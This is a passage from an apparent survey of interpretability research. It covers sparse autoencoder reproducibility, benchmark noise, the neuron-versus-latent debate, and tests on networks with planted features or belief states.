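Paulo and Belrose then paired each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. Pairing the most similar latents first doesn't always achieve this. Suppose latent A has a similarity of 0.9 with C and 0.8 with D, while B has 0.85 with C and 0.1 with D. Pairing A with C leaves B with D, for an average of 0.5. Pairing A with D and B with C gives 0.825. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every possibility. They ran it once on the encoder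 directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

By this standard, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

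The unshared latents may still be real features, since a model may have more features than one dictionary can hold and each run may select different ones. If each run drew its latents at random from about 78,000 genuine features, two runs would share 42% of their latents, and only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, of a run's latents would be missing from all eight others. The actual figure was 35%, so some latents appear in nearly every run and others in hardly any. The latents that rarely recur could come from a very large stock of rare features, or the SAE could be dividing up the activations arbitrarily.

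Descriptions don't settle which it is. Latents shared by more of the SAEs had higher auto-interpretability scores on average, but some unshared ones also scored well. One unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.865. Its best match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words.

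Larger dictionaries agreed less, as did dictionaries with more active latents, while longer training increased agreement. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty agreed more than top-k SAEs. Earlier researchers, using smaller dictionaries with that penalty, had found that more than 90% of latents recurred in GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose explain the disagreement by the loss having many local optima, so different starting points lead to different solutions. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

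Agreement between runs is only weak evidence that a map is faithful, because the runs use the same data and sparsity penalty and may make the same mistakes. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book-length theory of deep learning, notes that if two features always occur together in the training data, no reconstruction loss can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If every elephant in the text were equally pink, our small network would only ever compute multiples of $2e + p$ for elephants. Every run might then find a single "pink elephant" latent, and more text of the same kind would not help separate the two features.

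Runs may also agree only because they started from the same seed. Another team had matched latents between SAEs on neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the collection that team used had started from the same seed, and they think the matches probably depended on it.

### Larger dictionaries and smaller parts

Researchers can also vary the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find such a set.

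To test for completeness, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from its latents, so they could add a latent from a larger SAE to the sum in a smaller one, which they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and the sum now counts it twice. They call these latents reconstruction latents, and swap them in for the similar latents in the smaller SAE.

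There were too many combinations to test them all, so in GPT-2 the researchers instead classed a latent in the larger SAE as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7. They then added the novel latents and swapped the others in groups, moving step by step from 768 latents to 12,288. Reconstruction improved on average at each step, so the smaller dictionaries had missed some information altogether.

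Some latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, and activate only one for the same square.

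The sparsity penalty is lower for the nine latents. Suppose blue and square are represented by perpendicular unit vectors $u$ and $v$, and the activation for a blue square is $u + v$. Two latents of strength 1 reconstruct it at a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent along $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ reconstructs it with a strength of $\sqrt2$, at a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The single latent has the lower penalty even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

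The shortcut can misclassify a latent that combines several directions. The "blue square" direction has a similarity of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square", just enough to count as a reconstruction latent. A latent that combined three perpendicular directions equally would have a similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even if the smaller SAE already had all three. Leask and colleagues checked the threshold against latents' actual effect on reconstruction and found that those below it tended to improve reconstruction. The shortcut is therefore reasonable for the dictionary as a whole but less so for any one latent.

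To test whether latents are atomic, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE rebuilds each direction from a few parts. For example, it split the direction for "Einstein" into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts resembled latents from smaller SAEs.

This is good evidence that the larger dictionary contains combinations, but weaker evidence that the model has no unit for Einstein. Those three parts would fit Max Planck equally well, and the model presumably distinguishes the two. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and pick whichever suits the task. If the right size depends on the task, the number of latents in a dictionary isn't a finding about the model.

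### Scores that change between runs

One possible way to choose among differing dictionaries is to compare their benchmark scores. David Chanin audited the scores in SAEBench in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). Chanin first tested whether a score stays the same when the SAE is unchanged, by running each test five times with different random seeds on one SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The seeds affect choices such as which latents a judge model sees. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, scores from two single runs must differ by about $3.93s$ before the difference is statistically reliable.

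| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Probing, five latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

When Korznikov and colleagues probed with one latent, their trained SAE beat the one with a frozen decoder by 0.029. That difference would be too small to trust if each score came from a single run, but they used three runs for each.

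The last two tests in the table involve ablating latents. For spurious correlation removal, the researcher trains a probe on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are male, then ablates the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. For targeted probe perturbation, the researcher trains a probe for each of several related classes, such as professions, then ablates the latents that matter most to one probe and checks whether its performance drops more than the others'. When Chanin ablated 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

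A score can also be steady and still fail to distinguish one SAE from another. Chanin trained four variants of one design that differed in a single setting, with three seeds for each. Only seven of 34 scores varied between the variants by clearly more than the training noise. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and the others were causal editing and two versions of the probing test with 113 datasets. The auto-interpretability score was not among them. On several tests, each of the three seeds made a different variant look best, so a researcher who trained each variant once would have chosen the best one more or less by luck.

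The tests ranked four very different SAEs moderately similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the correlation was only 0.08 for the four similar variants. Probing with one latent and probing with ten tended to rank those variants in opposite orders. Chanin recommends against using spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. The probing test with 113 datasets was the most reliable, and Chanin suggests improving the other tests in the same way, by using many more datasets and fitting the probes more carefully.

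### Several explanations of one network

Averaging over more runs reduces noise, but it doesn't help when the data fit several answers equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would leave only one possible value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux and colleagues, treats explanations of a network as statistical estimates, which researchers should report with their uncertainty. It argues that a lack of identifiability helps explain why interpretability findings vary so much. It points to neuroscience, where different groups analysed the same brain scans to answer the same question and got different results.

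In another paper from 2025, Méloux and colleagues showed that the two usual ways of explaining a network's behaviour are both non-identifiable. A researcher can propose an algorithm and look for it in the network, or find the circuit, the part of the network responsible for the behaviour, and then work out what it computes. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026), one algorithm can therefore fit several circuits, and vice versa.

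Some of these explanations may differ only in wording, so it would help to know when two count as the same. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They turned this into a test that compares two models without first identifying either one's algorithm.

The test starts by making variants of each model. The researcher changes components outside the relevant circuit, which shouldn't affect how the model does the task. They then ask whether the first model's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the second model, where "close" means that a linear transformation can nearly turn one set into the other. They ask the same about the second model. Each yes counts 1, and if $s$ is the total after $n$ rounds of two comparisons, the score is

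$$\text{Congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

If the two models are indistinguishable from each other's variants, about half the comparisons come out yes, so $s/n$ and congruity are both near 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, $s/n$ is 2 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose algorithms they had written by hand. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 once. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between models with different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting models. Sun and Toneva then tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification, for which earlier researchers had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia. Congruity averaged 0.73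 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

These results are encouraging, but the test needs a known circuit, and an error in the circuit would produce variants that no longer work the same way. The test also can't show which algorithm the two models have in common. For feature maps, the definition is perhaps more useful than the test. If two maps of one network aren't equivalent, some change to the network should leave one map correct but not the other.

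### A map made of neurons

SAEs are supposed to improve on a simpler map, the list of the network's own neurons. An MLP turns an activation into a longer list of numbers, which are the neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and turns the result back into a list of the original length. Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, which most people attributed to superposition.

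In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. Cammarata works at the AI company Goodfire and helped find some of the original evidence for superposition while at OpenAI. He describes the essay in its subtitle as an "informal research essay and working hypothesis".

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, an early image model, they could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it on the same data, with the same number of neurons but newer architectural features, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but they didn't mix unrelated ones. The original paper on superposition had described a car feature spreading into a set of dog neurons.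 Cammarata, who co-wrote it, now thinks that no neuron in a later layer uses that combination.

Cammarata offers a different explanation for neurons that still look mixed. During training, a neuron comes to detect new things related to what it already detects. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization.

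For language models, the method is to study what activates each neuron and how it connects to others, and AI agents run many of the experiments. A neuron's value can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, researchers on a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by their most generous measure.

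These percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. In a note, Cammarata explains that including weaker activations adds more related topics. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the audit tool missed because it looked only at earlier text. Cammarata treats the figures as a rough guide. But the explanation is very flexible, because someone who knows the history from "iy" to "do it yourself" can see a connection that nobody would have predicted. A fair test would check how often judges find equally good connections between texts grouped at random.

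*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes objections from three other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said it misleads the public about the state of the field, and estimated that researchers can explain less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

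Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right. Someone could know the main job of 90% of the neurons and still have little idea how they work together to write a proof.

In November, Goodfire published more technical evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, or experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe neurons. Given a description, a judge could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time, though random text is an easy comparison, as it is for latents. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and substituted values that a model had predicted from the description. For strong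 activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They found that most neurons have one function, or one that matters far more than the rest, but they accept that some are mixed.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a reply under the name inneratom-ai, tested how far the sparsity result extends. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss may rise by 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody could read that many descriptions for a single token, even if every neuron had a clear one. inneratom-ai had not yet tested the 90% estimate.

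### Choosing between neurons and latents

Neurons have an advantage regardless of how readable they are, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. We therefore can't rotate their inputs without changing the computation, even if we reverse the rotation afterward. For example, if two neurons have inputs $(1, -1)$, ReLU turns these into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become $(\sqrt2, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. But in the residual stream, we could rotate every activation and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, and the model's output would stay nearly the same.

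Two researchers who study the same network will have the same list of neurons, whereas two SAEs trained on it may share only 30% of their latents. But the researchers' descriptions of those neurons can differ. To test a neuron map as Paulo and Belrose tested SAEs, independent teams would have to describe the same neurons and compare their descriptions.

Rival maps would also have to agree on what they are describing. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix unrelated things if judged by its inputs, but its output has a single effect, which is to make the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time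 or less.

Even if Cammarata is right about superposition, neurons may not be the best units, because a neuron can respond to several features without it. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways this can happen. In one, the features have perpendicular directions that lie across several neurons, as pink and ball do in our small network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, another early image model, the principal components of the activations were easier to interpret than the neurons and accounted better for what the network does. Cammarata's experiments suggest that architecture affects this, so AlexNet may not be a good guide to current models.

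The most direct comparison comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginnings of sentences, such as "The parents", and measured how strongly it preferred "are" to "is". They then kept only the units that seemed most important, set all others to their average values, and computed

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})},$$

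where $m$ is the strength of the preference and "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. If the whole model's preference is 4, the circuit's is 3.6 and the last is 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. They also checked that the preference disappeared when they removed the circuit and kept everything else.

About 200 neurons matched SAE latents, with nearly perfect results on both checks. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because researchers built circuits from the MLP's output instead of its neurons, which give circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by using a better method to pick the important units. For years, then, the apparent advantage of SAEs depended on researchers' choices that had little to do with the model. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, while an SAE needs an extra term for what it fails to reconstruct.

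This tie shows that neurons are good enough for one grammatical task, but not that they are the model's features. A map of neurons and an SAE on the residual stream might also both be right, since they describe different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where saving space matters more, but not in the neurons, where the interference would be too great.

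Stronger evidence would come from cases where two maps of the same MLP lead to different predictions. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for legal language, spread over forty neurons, while the neuron map describes each of the forty separately, with labels such as contracts, courts and Latin phrases. If the neurons work as a unit, later layers should respond to their combined pattern in a way that can't be predicted from their separate effects. If they work separately, switching off the contracts neuron should make the model worse at text about contracts but not at text about courts. Proponents of each map would have to write down their predictions before the experiment, and both maps should get the same number of units and the same help from AI agents.

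The choice of text could also decide the outcome. In a response to Goodfire, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron or latent whose strong activations are easy to describe on ordinary web pages might do something else on a prompt unlike any of them. Each map's makers should therefore have to predict the model's behaviour on prompts that neither side used to write its descriptions.

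## Tests on models whose features are known in advance

Researchers don't know the true features of a real network, but they can build a test case where the features are known. They choose the features, or a hidden variable, and use them to generate activations or training text. They then apply the mapping method as usual and compare the map with what they chose.

Researchers who construct activations as sums of directions they chose know the correct dictionary exactly. If they instead train a network on text in which they planted a variable, they need a theory to predict how the network will represent that variable.

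### Beliefs about a hidden process

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues derived such a prediction from the training data, which they generated with hidden Markov models. These models move at random among a few hidden states and emit a token at each move. One of them repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It has three states, one for each position. Someone who knows the rule but starts reading partway through has to infer the position from the tokens.

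Let $\eta$ be the list of probabilities that the reader gives to the states, which Shai and colleagues call a belief state. Let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. After seeing $x$, an ideal reader updates to

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

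Suppose the reader starts with a probability of 1/3 for each position and sees a 1. That token was either the fixed 1, with weight $\tfrac13 \times 1$, or the random token, with weight $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac12$. The weights sum to 1/2, so the probability is 2/3 that the random token comes next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. The belief state, in the order 0, 1, R, is $(\tfrac13, 0, \tfrac23)$. If the next token is 0, the same calculation gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$.

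Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For another process with three states, called Mess3, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences and fitted a linear map from its activations, each a list of 64 numbers, to the calculated points. The fractal appeared in the map's output and became sharper during training.

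Two checks suggest that the linear map from 64 numbers to a plane did not simply force the points into a fractal. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also reproduced the fractal on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input and refitted the map, it sent every activation to the centre of the triangle.

The activations might also have encoded only the probabilities for the next token, which the model has to compute anyway. Different beliefs can give the same next-token probabilities. In the repeating pattern, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after both "01" and "10", but the token after that must be 0 in the first case and has a 75% chance of being 1 in the second. To separate the two explanations, Shai and colleagues used a process with 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the points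 recovered from the network matched distances between belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. The comparison somewhat favours beliefs, because the linear map was fitted to them. The geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers, so a map of any single layer would have missed it.

Success at prediction doesn't guarantee a linear representation. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the 36-belief task without representing the beliefs linearly. They had not tested whether their trained networks used the geometry to update beliefs.

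In a later experiment, reported in *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested two predictions about how many dimensions a network's activations would use. They ran five independent processes at once and combined their outputs into a single token, one of 432, with nothing in it to show that it had parts. Each process needed three numbers to describe its state, so a joint representation would vary in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while five separate representations would need only $5 \times 2 = 10$. After training, about ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations. Networks with 480 numbers per activation gave similar results, although they had room for all 242 dimensions.

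### A hidden ring in natural-looking text

In these experiments the hidden processes generate the entire language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) instead adds one hidden variable to text written by a language model, Gemma-2-2B. Jerpelea steered the model at every token along one of eight SAE decoder directions. The directions were nearly perpendicular, and their latents did not activate together on ordinary text.

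The hidden variable determined which direction to use. Its eight states formed a ring. At each token, it stayed in the same state with probability 0.95 or moved to either neighbouring state with probability 0.025 each, so it stayed in a state for about 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens and trained a new student transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone.

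Jerpelea could also run Gemma under each of the eight directions and see how likely each made the next token. That was enough to calculate an ideal reader's beliefs:

$$b_t(j) \propto P_j(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\, T_{ij}.$$

The sum updates the previous beliefs to account for a possible move around the ring. The factor $P_j$ then raises the probability of states in which Gemma would have been likely to write the token that appeared.

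The ideal reader's most probable state was the true one 76% of the time. A linear probe on the student's activations found the true state 58% of the time and predicted the ideal beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.49. Jerpelea also trained a control student on text in which the variable could jump to any of the other seven states with equal probability. A probe on that student scored 52% and 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the first probe's success requires only recognising which direction is influencing the text, not knowledge of the ring. Before the variable's first move in each document, when knowledge of the ring can't help, the two students scored the same. This supports Jerpelea's view that the 0.08 difference in $R^2$ comes from knowing which moves are possible.

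Jerpelea also tested whether the student arranged the eight states themselves in a ring, by averaging the activations at all of each state's tokens and applying PCA to the averages. The first two components showed a ring with the states in the correct order. However, just after a move from, for example, state 2 to state 3, the activations may still contain traces of state 2. Such traces pull the averages of neighbouring states together and can produce a ring by themselves. When Jerpelea averaged only the activations at tokens before the first move, the ring disappeared from the first two components.

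A fainter ring survived. If $\mu_i$ is the average for state $i$, measured from the centre of all eight, a ring in the right order has the form

$$\mu_i \approx u\cos\frac{2\pi i}{8} + v\sin\frac{2\pi i}{8}$$

for some directions $u$ and $v$. The best such fit in layer 11 explained 38% of the variance among the averages, more than for any of the other 2,519 orderings of the states. In the control students, the true order ranked near the middle. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since even the best of twelve layers would put the true order first at most 0.5% of the time. But the effect is small. Averaged over all orderings, a fit like this explains 2/7 of the variance, or 29%, however the eight points are arranged.

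The remaining ring may also come from the student's beliefs. A good reader of text from state 3 would give some probability to states 2 and 4, in case a move had gone unnoticed. If the activations encode these probabilities linearly, the average activations will form a ring even if the directions for the eight states don't. Averaging only over tokens where the ideal reader is almost certain of the state would help distinguish these possibilities. Jerpelea did not intervene on the ring and describes the evidence about concept geometry as correlational. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence for belief tracking in more natural text than for a link between beliefs and the arrangement of concepts.

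### Geometry that fades during training

A network's geometry can also change after it has learned the planted structure. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained transformers on three toy languages. In the simplest, an input might contain an identification number, "dark red" and "small circle", and the correct answer would be the single token "red circle". There are two colours and four shapes, so there are eight possible answers. The answer tokens themselves don't indicate that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star.

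According to the theory of neural collapse, long training on such data should bring all inputs with the same answer to one point and space the eight points equally. Zhao and colleagues compared this prediction with a semantic one, in which inputs are more similar the more attributes they share. After about 30 passes through the data, the semantic prediction fitted the last layer well, with a correlation close to 1 in some models. After 10,000 passes, the semantic structure had weakened and the geometry had moved toward equal spacing. Both effects were stronger in larger models.

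The same rise and fall occurred in a language with a fixed sentence template and in one with nested phrases. In the nested language, semantic structure peaked later, and the narrowest models kept more of it. The researchers also reproduced the pattern in a model with no attention and only two tables of weights, so it doesn't depend on the details of transformers.

Two accurate maps of the same network, made at different stages, could therefore disagree about which concepts are close together. A linear probe might not detect the change. When eight points are all the same distance apart in seven dimensions, a linear probe can separate any four from the other four, so it could still identify the colour after the distances between points had stopped reflecting it.

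Shai and colleagues also made their five processes slightly dependent on one another, so that representing them separately lost some information useful for prediction. The networks still learned separate representations first, then gradually added dimensions to recover the lost information. A map made early in training would have exaggerated how separately the finished network represents the processes.

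These results don't show that large language models go through the same stages. Zhao and colleagues note that such models usually aren't trained on the same text many times, and they leave open whether semantic geometry also fades when almost all the data is new.

### Recovering a planted dictionary

SAEs can be tested without training a language model. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations as sums of planted feature directions, which is exactly the form that SAEs assume. There were 16,384 of these directions in a space of 768 dimensions. Some features were much more common than others, some tended to occur together, and many could occur only if a more general feature did, as "pig" requires "mammal".

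The researchers matched each latent to a planted feature and computed its F1 score, which is high only if the latent is active on most occurrences of the feature and seldom active otherwise. The best SAEs averaged about 0.88. Probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so most of the information the SAEs missed was available in the activations.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still recover the features poorly. The matching pursuit SAE, which picks its latents one at a time to reduce the error left by the previous ones, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features, its reconstruction improved and its recovery got worse. Korznikov and colleagues had a similar result with 3,200 planted features, where several SAE designs explained 67% to 73%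 of the variance but recovered almost none of the features.

Planted features can also show that a benchmark is unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* includes a perfect dictionary, made from the true directions and activations. The test for removing spurious correlations ranked this dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Sparse probing agreed much better with the true quality of the dictionaries. However, its easiest version scored almost every SAE above 0.99, even though the average similarity between their latents and the planted directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The auto-interpretability score can't be checked this way, because the planted features have no text for a language model to describe.

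### Matched latents that never activate

A latent can point along a feature's direction and still fail to detect the feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) demonstrated this with a toy network trained to compress 32 features into eight numbers and then reconstruct them. Each feature was absent 95% of the time, and training gave some features more weight than others. The network dropped the ten features with the least weight and represented the other 22 well.

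Bal trained two top-k SAEs on these activations, each with 128 latents. The good SAE kept four latents active at a time and recovered all 22 features by Bal's standard, which required a latent whose decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the feature's direction. The other SAE was deliberately poor and kept 13 latents active. Bal presented each feature alone in 500 samples and checked whether the latent with the closest direction ever became active. In the good SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents never became active, compared with 17 of 22 in the poor one.

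Bal's abstract overstates the result when it says that up to 77% of features that passed the 0.90 standard had inactive latents. That figure is 17 of the poor SAE's 22 closest matches, counted whether or not they passed, and Bal names only one of the 17 that passed. When Bal retrained both SAEs with a more reproducible procedure, 18 of the poor SAE's matches passed the standard, and three of those 18 were never active. In the good SAE, two of the 22 matches were again never active.

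These two had cosine similarities above 0.999, so a poor match was not the cause. Suppose a network represents "hot" along a unit vector $d$ and "cold" along $-d$, which saves space and causes little trouble if the two seldom occur together. An SAE latent has decoder direction $d$ and computes its value as $\mathrm{ReLU}(d \cdot x)$. For a hot input, $x = d$ and the value is 1. For a cold input, $x = -d$, so the dot product is −1 and the value is 0. The latent can therefore detect only "hot", even though its direction matches both features perfectly if the researcher ignores the sign.

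The same latent can still steer the network toward "cold" if the researcher sets its value to −1, because the decoder then adds $-d$, the direction for "cold". Ablating the latent on a cold input does nothing, because its value is already zero. In one of Bal's pairs, steering this way changed the intended feature 310 times as much as it changed the other features on average, while ablation had no effect. The SAE's encoder never produces a negative value, so the result shows that the decoder direction is useful for steering, but not that the latent represents "cold" in normal operation.

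Keeping the sign would solve this part of the problem, because the latent's similarity to "cold" would be close to −1 and fail the standard. It might also reveal a different latent that does detect "cold", since Bal tested only the closest of the 128. In the poor SAE, latents could also stay inactive because others always take the 13 available places. Running the encoder on examples of the feature would reveal this with very little computation, whereas comparing directions would not.

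Bal also examined a published SAE for GPT-2 small. For each of 83 concepts, Bal wrote eight texts about the concept and eight that were not, and estimated the concept's direction from the difference between the two sets' average activations. Even with the matching standard lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those latents was never active on its concept. With one case in seven, the exact 95% confidence interval for the rate of such latents runs from 0.4% to 58%, and any error in the estimated directions adds to the uncertainty.

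### From planted features to large models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE design that fails on planted features is very unlikely to work on a language model, because the planted data already meets the SAE's main assumption. A failure is therefore more informative than a success, since a method that recovers planted features that are straight directions may still fail on a model whose features are curved.

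A method that fails on a synthetic model may not fail on a real one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to choose how many features to plant and how strongly to correlate them without knowing the values for any real model. They also trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 16,384 features, because they assumed that SAEs for real models also have too few latents to cover every feature. They warn of "unknown unknowns", aspects of real networks that nobody has thought to include. Their results do agree with several findings from language models, for example that supervised probes outperform SAE latents and that matching pursuit SAEs score poorly on benchmarks. This agreement gives some reason to trust the kinds of failure they found, but not the exact rates.

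The gap is larger for the theory of belief states. The 2024 experiments used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues expect beliefs about natural language to need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A language model would then have to compress them, and the theory doesn't yet predict which parts it would keep.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for belief states by searching for groups of latents whose combined activity fills a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. On a small transformer trained on five known processes, the method recovered all five, with an average $R^2$ of 0.61. Levinson then applied it to a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, and found 13 candidate groups. For each group, he tested whether an activation's position in the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities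 better than any single latent did. Five of the 13 passed on at least one of two sets of samples, while none of three randomly assembled groups did.

Three random groups are too few to establish much. If random groups passed as often as candidate groups, all five passes would still fall among the 13 candidates about 29% of the time. Steering scores didn't separate the two kinds of group either. The random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36, and most of the candidate groups scored in the same range. Levinson says the main remaining obstacle is the lack of data with known answers.

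Researchers can know some of the answers in advance by putting the variable in a large model's prompt. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that pretrained models encode their predictions about number sequences as points on curved surfaces, but the paper does not extend this to ordinary text. Park and colleagues (2025) gave language models random walks on a graph, and the models' representations of the tokens came to resemble the graph.

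The second result may have a simpler explanation. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* points out that a model could do the task by copying, predicting B after A if B followed A earlier. Consecutive tokens in a walk are always neighbours on the graph, so this rule gives valid steps without any map. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks from two graphs and found that the model represented both at once, in perpendicular subspaces. They think copying alone would be unlikely to produce this, and they concluded from their interventions that models both copy and infer the graph. So even when researchers know what they planted, they may disagree about how the model arrived at the matching geometry.

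Jerpelea proposes a test that uses a variable already present in natural text, perhaps part of its syntax, rather than a planted one. A researcher would take a model whose training data is public, such as OLMo, and estimate from that data how the variable changes from token to token. The researcher would then predict the variable's geometry in the model before examining the activations.

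## Interventions on single features

A researcher who plants features in a network can check a map against them, but in an ordinary language model, the label on a latent is only a hypothesis about what the model does with that direction. To test it, the researcher changes the activation along the direction and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected from the label. Interchange interventions do this for all the variables of a proposed algorithm, but many maps consist of claims about individual latents.

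### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

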